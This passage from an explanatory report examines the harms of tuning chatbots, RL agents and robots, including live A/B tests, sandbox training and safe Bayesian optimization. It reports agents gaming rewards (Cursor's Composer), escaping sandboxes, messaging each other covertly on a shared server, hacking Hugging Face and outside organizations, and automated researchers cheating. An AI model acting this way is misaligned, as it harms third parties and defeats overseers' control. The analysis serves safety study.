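1. They tested 20 configurations on users and 100 in the simulator, spread widely over the possible settings.
2. They fitted the model and used it to choose 30 promising configurations.
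3. They ran those 30 in the simulator and updated the model.
4. They tested the best of them, about ten, on users.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 once.

The search found clearly better settings with 40 live tests and 160 simulated ones. Step 3 also protects users, since the simulator can often rule out configurations that the model selected mainly because their results were uncertain.

However, most of the first 20 live configurations broke at least one of the limits. These 20 were half of the live tests, and they ran before the model could be used to protect users. Later batches kept to the limits more often. Letham and Bakshy note that the simulator could cover a wider range of settings than the live tests. Developers could therefore explore that range in the simulator and keep the first live settings close to the current ones.

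Extra simulations can't remove all the uncertainty. From a theorem that Letham and Bakshy cite, it follows that

V ≥ (1 − ρ²)V₀

where V₀ is the uncertainty (variance) that the live tests alone would leave, V is what remains after adding simulations, and ρ is the correlation between simulated and live results. If ρ is 0.8, at least 36% of the uncertainty remains however many simulations the developers run. The limits in the Facebook tests also concerned metrics of the service's own performance. A simulator that predicts comments well may say nothing about distress.

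### Assistants that learn from reactions

An important hyperparameter for a chatbot is how much weight its training gives to users' approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a small search over this weight at Meta. They trained a model to predict whether a user would give a response a heart, called a Love reaction, and used the prediction as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of the chatbot, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

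| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished. Only about one response in 1,000 originally received a heart, so the 28% gain amounts to 280 more hearts per million responses, compared with about 21,000 more responses containing "bye".

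A premature goodbye is a small harm, but the test could have missed larger ones. The main outcome it measured in live use was the rate of Love reactions, which rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Both new versions had scored lower on safety in offline tests. Han and colleagues do not report how often the live versions gave harmful answers, so nobody can calculate users' exposure to such answers from the results.

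The company Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on live use continuously. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), a simplified reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

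0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Developers choose this threshold, and it determines how often the model interrupts people. The training method needs data from the current version, so Cursor kept releasing new ones, and it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect its data. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

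Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version can ship every five hours. Cursor trains on real users because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. Each version has to pass automatic tests before release. In a live comparison, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

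Composer also learned to cheat in two ways. Cursor originally discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts those calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask needless questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward before edits became too rare.

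Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because users who are trying to get work done will object. This is plausible for faults that users notice. But if a programmer accepts an edit with a hidden security flaw, the edit stays in the code and the programmer doesn't complain, so the measures of retained edits and user complaints both improve.

### The GPT-4o update

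OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that a harmful change can pass a live test. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI often tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them. This update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. A search that varies one setting at a time can't detect such combined effects.

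OpenAI then tried the combined model on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. The results were good, as were those of most offline tests. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company launched the model based on the positive results.

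The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The small test had limited the number of people exposed, but OpenAI could not detect the problem from it, because all three live measures depended on what users liked, and people tend to like flattery. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not given enough thought to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

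### Why harm to users is hard to count

A sensor or a witness can usually record a collision when it happens, but the harm from a chatbot may appear weeks later, when somebody has quit a job or stopped taking a medicine. By then the A/B test is over. Some tests keep a small group on the old version for a month or more to catch slow effects, but Xu and colleagues found that LinkedIn learned nothing from most of these tests.

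Developers also can't easily tell which users were harmed. Some users would have quit their jobs anyway, so developers can only compare how often users quit in each group. The groups are too small to detect rare harms reliably. If a variant doubles the rate of serious incidents from 1 to 2 per 100,000 users, a test on 100,000 people would show one additional incident on average, which could easily be due to chance. After a launch to 10 million people, the same increase would mean about 100 additional incidents.

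Averages can hide harm in particular kinds of conversation. In a 2026 study quoted on Willison's blog, Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, well above other topics. If conversations about spirituality made up 1% of all traffic, a variant that doubled their sycophancy rate to 76% would raise the overall rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

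Developers can count some of this harm if they plan to do so before the test. People or another model could check a sample of conversations from every group for flattery, dangerous advice and signs of distress, with a larger sample for sensitive topics. This would give developers a measure of harm to use in live tuning, though it would miss what happens after the conversation ends.

### Is a controlled test safer than a launch?

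Companies can reply that live tests are a safety measure. Nobody can foresee every effect of a change, so it's better for 1% of users to encounter a problem than for all of them. The handbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* recommends ramping up, which means gradually increasing the share of users who receive a change, for this reason.

The example with ten variants supports this if the alternative is an untested launch. The full search added 7,000 harmful answers, whereas launching one of the ten at random to everyone would have added an average of 5,000 a day. The search therefore does less harm unless the company would withdraw a bad launch within about a day and a half, and OpenAI took longer than that to withdraw its own.

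But the company could also keep the current version, which adds no harm. Most variants in a search would never have been launched, so the search didn't spare anyone from them. The benefit of the final choice therefore has to justify exposing users to them. This is easier to argue if the goal of the search is a safer chatbot than if it is more hearts.

The reply also holds only if the test measures the relevant harm and somebody acts on the result. Otherwise the test exposes more users to the harm and gives the company false confidence in the launch, as happened with GPT-4o. The reply also assumes that the harm is small enough to put right afterward, so it doesn't justify trying a setting that might encourage suicide, even on a small group.

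Developers can also ask for volunteers. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it planned to let some users opt in to early versions. Unlike most users in an ordinary A/B test, volunteers know that they are testing something. But they are likely to be more enthusiastic and less vulnerable than the average user, so a version that doesn't harm them may still harm others.

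## Language-model agents trained with real tools

A language-model agent works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands, looking at the results and trying again. Agentic reinforcement learning trains the model by trial and error on such tasks. Most attempts take place on temporary virtual computers, so the harm from tuning depends largely on whether the agents stay inside them.

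### From attempts to an update

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a program. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an open-source agent called ROME, divides training into three stages that repeat:

1. The model works on the task. Each action, such as a command, returns an observation, such as an error message, until the attempt ends.
2. A program scores the attempt, for example by running tests that the repaired code should pass.
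3. The algorithm uses many scored attempts to update the model, and the next attempts use the new version.

The model usually makes several attempts at the same task so that the algorithm can compare them. A common formula gives each attempt an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the attempt's score, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that task. The update makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of 16 attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

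A flawed task can therefore teach bad behavior effectively. Suppose a task is impossible, 15 honest attempts fail, and one attempt scores 1 by cheating. The cheating attempt gets an advantage of 3.87, more than twice the advantage of each honest success in the first example. A model that earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend is said to be reward hacking. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), tasks that allow cheating or can't be solved without it contribute disproportionately to misbehavior.

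### Copies and live connections

A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer where the agent can run commands. ROME's sandbox system can run tens of thousands of environments at once. Each task has its own sandbox, so a crash or a deleted file should not affect anything else. The system also restricts each sandbox's network access.

The command line, files and code in a sandbox are usually copies or temporary versions. ROME's developers also built an imitation online shop from real product catalogs and had language models play some of the users. An agent can order the wrong item there without anyone losing anything.

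Other parts of the training environment may connect to the outside world. A browser can load live websites, and programs often need software packages from the internet. OpenAI's sandboxes got these packages from an internal server that had limited internet access. Agents in separate sandboxes may share such a server. When a company trains on live product use, as Cursor does, the agent works with real users and their files.

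### Which settings matter

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of training language models on math problems, with some tests on code. The models did not use tools, so a bad run could only waste computing time.

Three choices mattered most: how the algorithm handles attempts by slightly outdated versions of the model, which formula turns advantages into updates, and how precisely the computer calculates the model's output probabilities. In one comparison, higher precision raised the estimated best achievable success rate from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer answers also raised this estimate but slowed early progress.

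Some update formulas need more tuning than others. Many have a clipping threshold, which limits the influence of actions whose probability has changed a lot since the attempt. Changing this threshold affected the final success rate with a formula called DAPO, but thresholds of 4, 5 and 8 gave about the same results with another, called CISPO. A developer who chooses CISPO can probably skip most of the search over that setting.

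Agents with tools have further settings that directly affect safety, such as how long they may keep trying and how much reward they get for giving up safely. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the second setting. Success earns 1, an error earns 0, and a safe fallback, such as asking for help, earns c. An agent that succeeds with probability p earns more on average by trying than by falling back only if p is greater than c.

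This causes trouble early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds. If c is too high, the agent learns to fall back every time and misses the practice it needs. In a simulated maze, a standard algorithm almost never used the fallback when c was 0.1. At 0.2 it made some progress and then stalled. At every tested value from 0.3 upward, it soon fell back every time. Arora and colleagues conclude that developers would have to tune c for every combination of model and task. With a real database, the runs at the lowest values would produce agents that guess in cases where they should stop.

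Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximizes

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

The first logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, so training still pushes the model to solve the task. Arora and colleagues trained one model on math problems with five values of c at once and described the desired level of caution in the prompt. On problems from the AIME contest, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while success fell by only 3.1 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

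If this also works for agents with real tools, developers could replace five training runs with one and choose the level of caution afterward. The experiments covered mazes, math and Minesweeper, and mistakes in these tasks have no consequences outside the program.

### How large the search is

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The largest run took 100,000, so at least three quarters of the total went into other runs. The first comparisons took about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each. The researchers later changed one part of their best recipe at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run.

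Their figures imply that a run of 3,500 GPU-hours includes roughly 2,300 updates with 768 attempts each, or about 1.8 million attempts. If agents with tools were trained at the same scale and one attempt in a million damaged an outside system, twenty exploratory runs would cause about 36 such incidents.

Khatri and colleagues also show how to shorten the search by predicting a run's success rate from its early results. They fit the curve

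R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

where R(C) is the success rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, M is the point at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. For their recommended recipe, M is 2,542 and B is 1.92, so the model makes 90% of the gain in 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% in 16,000. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 8,000, so developers could stop many runs halfway.

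Such a curve predicts success but not safety. A robot is often clumsiest at the start of training, but a language-model agent may become more dangerous as it becomes more capable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that unauthorized messages between agents and attempts to probe off-limits systems both became more frequent during a training run. Where this happens, stopping a run halfway avoids more than half of the violations, but short trials make the final, full-length run look safer than it is.

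### Side effects during training

During reinforcement learning, ROME repeatedly carried out unauthorized activity outside its intended sandbox, which its developers discovered through security alerts rather than training scores.

OpenAI had a similar problem in May and June 2026, when it began training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the environments, it had not enabled internet access or communication between agents. The agents still began leaving messages for one another on the shared package server, and an agent first reached the internet through it on May 26. On July 4, heavy agent activity caused the server to fail.

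An internal team had seen some of this behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant it was. OpenAI's account does not describe the training runs as a hyperparameter search, but they would count toward tuning harm if OpenAI used them to choose settings for later models.

Anthropic's most clearly documented case is closer to ordinary tuning. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was adding notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even when no task had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also earning reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and continued from an earlier version. The discarded training resembles a failed run, although the only harm Anthropic describes is that the model learned bad habits.

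In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month to check them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

### Incidents during evaluation

An evaluation tests a model without updating it. The best-known incidents of 2026 happened during evaluations of hacking ability, for which the companies had switched off some safeguards.

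In July, OpenAI tested several models on 898 tasks that required them to break into software. None of its models had ever solved 198 of these tasks. Agents that got stuck set up a new message board, regained internet access and looked for solutions elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and obtained credentials and some private data. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Fortune (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

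OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations. The models had been looking for a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner left the connection open. One model kept attacking after recognizing its target was real, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped attacking.

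| Incident | Activity | What the agents reached | Part of tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, 2025 | Training | Systems outside the intended sandbox | Unknown |
| OpenAI, May to early July 2026 | Training | OpenAI's package server and the internet | Unknown |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Evaluation | Hugging Face, other services and OpenAI's own systems | No evidence |
| Anthropic, April to July 2026 | Evaluation | Three outside organizations | No evidence |

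The evaluation incidents still matter for tuning, because developers have to evaluate each configuration to compare it with the others. If the test were unsafe, a search with 20 configurations would run it 20 times, and any resulting harm would count as tuning harm.

They would also have to check the logs for that harm, because an incident count of zero is weak evidence if nobody has looked. Only six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, and neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

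### Models that nobody releases

A discarded language model is the equivalent of a discarded robot run. The OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model, and OpenAI has since quarantined its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A safety record that covered only released models would omit the entire incident.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

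Rejecting a model at this stage protects customers, but it can't undo anything the model did during training. The tests can also miss serious problems. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not indicate misalignment as severe as the incidents later revealed.

### When AI systems run the search

AI agents can now propose and run training experiments themselves, which makes it cheap to discard a configuration. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel:

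1. Each agent read earlier research and the results so far, then proposed a training method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scored the model, and the agents used the result to plan further experiments.

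They tried 44 to 221 methods per problem, 1,660 in all. The best method for each problem closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. Each training run took half an hour, and all of them together took about 830 GPU-hours, less than 1% of what the largest run by Khatri and colleagues used.

The harm from this search was probably negligible because the trained models were small and the researchers tested them on benchmarks. The same procedure would be riskier for large agents with network access. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human, so developers have little financial reason to limit the number of proposals.

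The automated researchers also need supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded work sessions. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others hid a step that broke the rules. The monitor that approved the code checked for cheating, but a search with real tools would also need a check on whether a proposed setting could make the trained model dangerous.

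### What the law counts

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Other EU laws still apply to the exempt activities.

The 2026 incidents don't fit this distinction well. The companies meant to keep the tests inside a sandbox, but the agents acted on real systems. An accidental escape is arguably not a test in real-world conditions, because nobody intended to try the system there. But the exclusion arguably stops covering a test once it affects outsiders. The exclusion is easier to defend for a research model that never goes on sale than for a model already on the market.

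Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers the first attempt to settle the matter. In October, the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. In early December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that it could open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

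If the broad reading of the exclusion prevails, a company could make dozens of exploratory runs without having to account for them under the Act, even if some affected outside systems. California's collision reporting rules for self-driving cars make no such exception.

### How much a sandbox can solve

There is a good case that sandboxes make the problem small. Nearly all of an agent's mistakes, such as broken code or deleted files, disappear when the virtual computer is deleted. When Anthropic checked recent internal evaluations that used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used misconfigurations, but without compromising any outside system. The three break-ins involved an open connection that the testers could have found by checking the setup.

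Monitoring can catch many of the remaining cases. OpenAI had not monitored the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but it later estimated that its current system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate their output. If generating attempts accounts for 70% of the cost of training, a typical figure in *Let It Flow*, monitoring adds about 14% to the cost of a run.

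Researchers can study dangerous configurations without giving the resulting agents any real systems to attack. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, then tested it in a simulation where another language model made up the result of every command. The trained model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies.

The opposing view is that useful agents have to learn from the real world, because websites change, other people's software fails in unexpected ways, and users are hard to imitate. Training only on copies might also make an agent more likely to mistake real systems for simulated ones, although no experiment has tested this. Two of the three Claude models continued their attacks partly because they took real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic has called for a discussion of how to weigh the realism of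 internet access against its risks.

The need for realism is a better reason to do some training with live tools than to run the whole hyperparameter search with them. Developers can compare update formulas, numerical precision and batch sizes on math or coding problems in a closed sandbox, then give only the best one or two configurations access to real tools. As with tuning a robot in simulation, this depends on whether the ranking carries over. Khatri and colleagues found that their recipe scaled just as predictably when they trained on math and code together, but they left agents that act over many steps for future work. Settings such as the time limit or the reward for giving up probably need some testing with live tools, because they determine what an agent does when a real service fails.

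The risk of a sandbox escape grows with the number of runs in a search, even when runs fail independently. The risk is higher when runs share services, because a weakness found in one run could spread to the others. OpenAI's agents, for example, shared a server and told one another how to get past its restrictions. Closing off shared services and stopping every run after the first escape would reduce this danger more than making each agent slightly safer.

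Developers can also keep more of the product's safeguards on while they tune. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Comparing learning rates does not require turning such safeguards off, though evaluating hacking ability may.

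## Searching without testing unsafe settings

Developers who have to tune on a real machine could avoid most of the harm by testing only settings that are very likely to be safe. Safe Bayesian optimization starts from a setting that already works and uses earlier tests to predict what untested settings will do. Most of the research concerns controllers, which are control programs with a few adjustable numbers, and one test of a controller often takes only seconds.

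### Predicting an untested setting

Suppose the warehouse robot follows a marked route, and its developers must choose the steering gain, a whole number from 1 to 15 that determines how sharply the robot corrects its course. They score each test drive from 0 to 100. A score below 50 means the robot swings so far off the route that it could hit a shelf, so the score measures both performance and safety.

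A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every gain, including those nobody has tested. Before the first test, the developers state the score they expect, m, and how far off they might be, s (a standard deviation). They also choose a kernel, a rule for how strongly the scores of two settings are correlated. The closer the settings, the higher the correlation ρ. After one test with the result y, the model's estimates for another setting are

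prediction = m + ρ(y − m)

uncertainty = s√(1 − ρ²)

if the measurement has no noise. Say the developers expect 60 with a standard deviation of 15, and gain 1 scores 70. If neighboring gains have a correlation of 0.9, the model predicts 69 for gain 2, with an uncertainty of 6.5. Gain 4 is three steps away and has a correlation of only 0.39, so the prediction is 64 and the uncertainty is almost 14, close to the original 15. With more tests, the model combines all the results and gives more weight to those from similar settings.

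The kernel's length scale determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. If it is too long, the model treats distant settings as similar and becomes overconfident about untried settings.

### How SafeOpt chooses a test

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, the best-known safe search method, in 2015. The developers give it at least one safe setting, a minimum score h and a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that the score can change per unit of the setting. In the example, h is 50 and L is 10 points per step of gain. SafeOpt then repeats these steps:

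1. It calculates a range for every setting x, from a lower end ℓ(x) to an upper end u(x), by adding and subtracting β times the uncertainty from the prediction. If an earlier range was tighter at either end, it keeps that end.
2. It works out the safe set. A new setting x′ enters the set if ℓ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h for some x that is already in it. In words, even if x has the lowest plausible score and the score then falls as steeply as possible, x′ still reaches the minimum.
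3. It finds the safe settings that may be the best, meaning those whose upper end is at least as high as the highest lower end in the safe set.
4. It finds the safe settings that may enlarge the set. These are settings from which some x′ outside the set would qualify if the score turned out to be u(x).
5. Among the settings from steps 3 and 4, it tests the one with the widest range and updates the model.

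In the example, β is 2 and the measurements have a standard deviation of 2 points. After gain 1 scores 70, its range is 66 to 74. Gain 2 is safe because 66 − 10 = 56, but gain 3 isn't, because 66 − 20 = 46. The range for gain 2 is 55 to 82, so it may be the best gain, and testing it may enlarge the safe set. Its range is much wider than gain 1's, so SafeOpt tests it next.

| Test | Gain | Score | Range afterward | Safe set afterward |
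|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70 | 66 to 74 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 78 | 73 to 81 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 66 | 63 to 70 | 1 to 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 57 | 53 to 61 | 1 to 5 |

SafeOpt skips gain 3 at first because gain 4 has a wider range of possible scores, 58 to 96, so testing it can reveal more. After the fourth test, the safe set stops growing. If the true score of gain 5 is 57, gain 6 could score as low as 47, and no number of further tests at gain 5 can rule that out. Gains 1, 2 and 3 could all still be the best, though gain 1 is barely in contention, and the remaining tests mainly distinguish between them.

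### The guarantee and its assumptions

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended SafeOpt to several safety measures, which can be separate from performance. A setting must meet the limit on every measure to enter the safe set. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every test in the search meets every safety limit. After a finite number of tests, the method also finds a setting nearly as good as the best one it can reach safely.

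This guarantee covers the entire search, so the risk doesn't accumulate from test to test as it does with guarantees that each cover a single training run. With δ at 1%, the chance of any violation is at most 1%, whether the search takes 10 tests or 100.

The theorem relies on four assumptions:

- The developers have a safe setting to start from.
- They know a valid Lipschitz constant.
- The measurement noise has a known size and is rarely much larger (strictly bounded noise qualifies).
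- They know an upper limit B on the complexity of the unknown function. Its technical name is the RKHS norm, and it grows when the score varies more, or more abruptly, than the kernel would lead one to expect.

B matters because it sets the width of the ranges. In the theorem,

β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where σ is the size of the noise and γ is the most information that the tests so far could have provided. If B is 10, β must be more than 10, which makes the ranges over five times as wide as with the β of 2 in the example. Wide ranges are safer, but they may leave the search with nothing it is allowed to test.

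### Tests on a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to use SafeOpt on a real robot, a small four-rotor drone. They tuned two gains that controlled how the drone moved to a point one meter away, choosing from 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly have caused a crash. The search started from a stable but poor controller and ran 30 tests of five seconds each.

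None of the 30 combinations fell below the minimum performance, and the final controller was fast and smooth. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have begun with the combination whose performance was most uncertain, and that combination made the drone unstable.

In their next experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a more sophisticated controller, scored it by how closely the drone followed its target position, and again defined safety as a minimum score. Aggressive settings scored well because they moved the drone quickly, but they also amplified measurement noise. The search moved toward these settings until the drone crashed badly, and the researchers stopped the experiment.

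The researchers then added a separate limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's rotation speed, because rapid rotation is a sign of dangerous oscillation. With this limit, the search stopped before reaching the dangerous region and still improved the controller. SafeOpt can only protect against dangers that the developers measure. The live tests of GPT-4o had a similar limitation, because all their measures depended on what users liked. The drone crash should also be counted as a harm of tuning, although the final controller was safe.

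In another test, the drone flew in a circle with a radius of one meter. The researchers treated its speed as a context, an outside condition that the model accounts for but the search does not optimize. They used what the model had learned at 1 meter per second to identify safe settings for slightly higher speeds. The drone gradually reached 1.8 meters per second while staying within its limits, using gentler settings at higher speeds.

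For these experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant from the theorem's method because it is hard to choose, and a wrong value can make the search either too conservative or unsafe. Their version counts a setting as safe if the lower end of its own range is above the limit. In the steering example, this version would have excluded gain 5, whose range before its test was 48 to 69. Dropping the constant preserves the safety guarantee if β is large enough, but they also fixed β at 2.

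### Crossing an unsafe gap

SafeOpt can't reach a good setting if every path to it leads through unsafe ones. If gain 6 would score 48 and gain 11 would score 90, the search in the example would never find gain 11.

GoSafe, which Baumann and colleagues introduced in 2021, can find safe settings that are separated from the known safe set by unsafe ones. It needs a backup controller and uses the robot's state during a test as well as the final result. When the known safe set stops growing, GoSafe tries a setting outside it and monitors the robot continuously. If the robot is about to leave the states from which the backup controller can recover, the backup takes over and the test ends. If the robot completes the test without the backup, GoSafe starts a second safe region from the new setting.

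Baumann and colleagues demonstrated this on a Furuta pendulum, a rotating arm that has to keep a rod balanced upright. In 2023, Sukhija and colleagues extended the approach to systems with more state variables, including a robot arm.

With a backup controller, gain 11 can be tried even if it would be unsafe for a whole test, as long as a person or the controller can stop the robot in time. This works for a robot that can brake, but not for one that has already dropped its load. GoSafe also requires knowing which states the backup can recover from, and it has to detect trouble early enough for the backup to work.

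### How common safe searches are

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema et al., 2026) reviewed 110 papers in which researchers used Bayesian optimization to tune physical machines. In 57 of them, the search had no extensions, for safety or anything else. Only 16 used safe exploration.

Another 10 used unknown constraints. This approach requires the final setting to stay within limits that the search has to learn, but allows violations along the way. Five more dealt with crash constraints, which apply when a test may fail before it produces a score, for example because an operator stops an unstable robot. (Some papers fall into more than one of these groups.)

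The simplest way to handle a crash is to record a very low score. But a sudden drop from good scores to a huge penalty violates the model's assumption that similar settings have similar scores, and can make its predictions worse. Some methods therefore replace the missing score with a pessimistic prediction, while others train a second model to predict which settings will crash. All of these methods need some crashes to occur before they can learn to avoid them.

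A few methods set a failure budget, which allows the search a limited number of violations. This is the closest thing to a direct limit on harm from tuning that Stenger and colleagues describe. Developers still have to decide how many failures are acceptable and make sure that no single one is catastrophic.

The low share of safe searches isn't necessarily alarming. Many of the machines were laboratory equipment, such as pendulums, that could fail without hurting anyone. When a crash only means a failed test, a few crashes can be worth accepting because bolder exploration may find a better controller. This reasoning applies less well to the medical papers. The survey lists 17, mostly about devices such as exoskeletons and artificial legs. Eleven used the plain method, and none appears among the safe searches. The devices may well have had other safeguards, such as a narrow range of permitted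 settings, but the search itself did not predict whether a setting was safe for the wearer.

### When the ranges are too narrow

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) argues that SafeOpt's guarantee rarely applies in practice. The theoretical β often makes the ranges so wide that the search can't proceed, so researchers replace it with a fixed number. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2, and others have used 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation that used the theoretical value.

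According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, a fixed β roughly limits the probability of failure for each test, rather than for the whole search. If the model is right and β is 2, a setting at the edge of the safe set has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. After 30 such tests with independent errors, the chance of at least one violation would be about 50%. Most tests are not at the edge, so the actual risk is lower, but it still grows with the number of tests.

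To find out whether this causes real problems, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 artificial functions with a complexity of 10. For each function, they first drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process to each set. With β at 2, on average, 27% of the fitted models had ranges that missed the true function somewhere.

They then ran 10,000 complete searches per function, each with 20 tests. They compared a fixed β of 2 with the theoretical formula, which they ran with the correct complexity limit of 10, a limit that was too low and one that was unnecessarily high. The final score is the value of the chosen setting on a scale where 0% is the safety limit and 100% is the best possible value.

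| Method | Searches with a violation, average | Searches with a violation, worst function | Searches that never got started | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, limit 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, limit 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, limit 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
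| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

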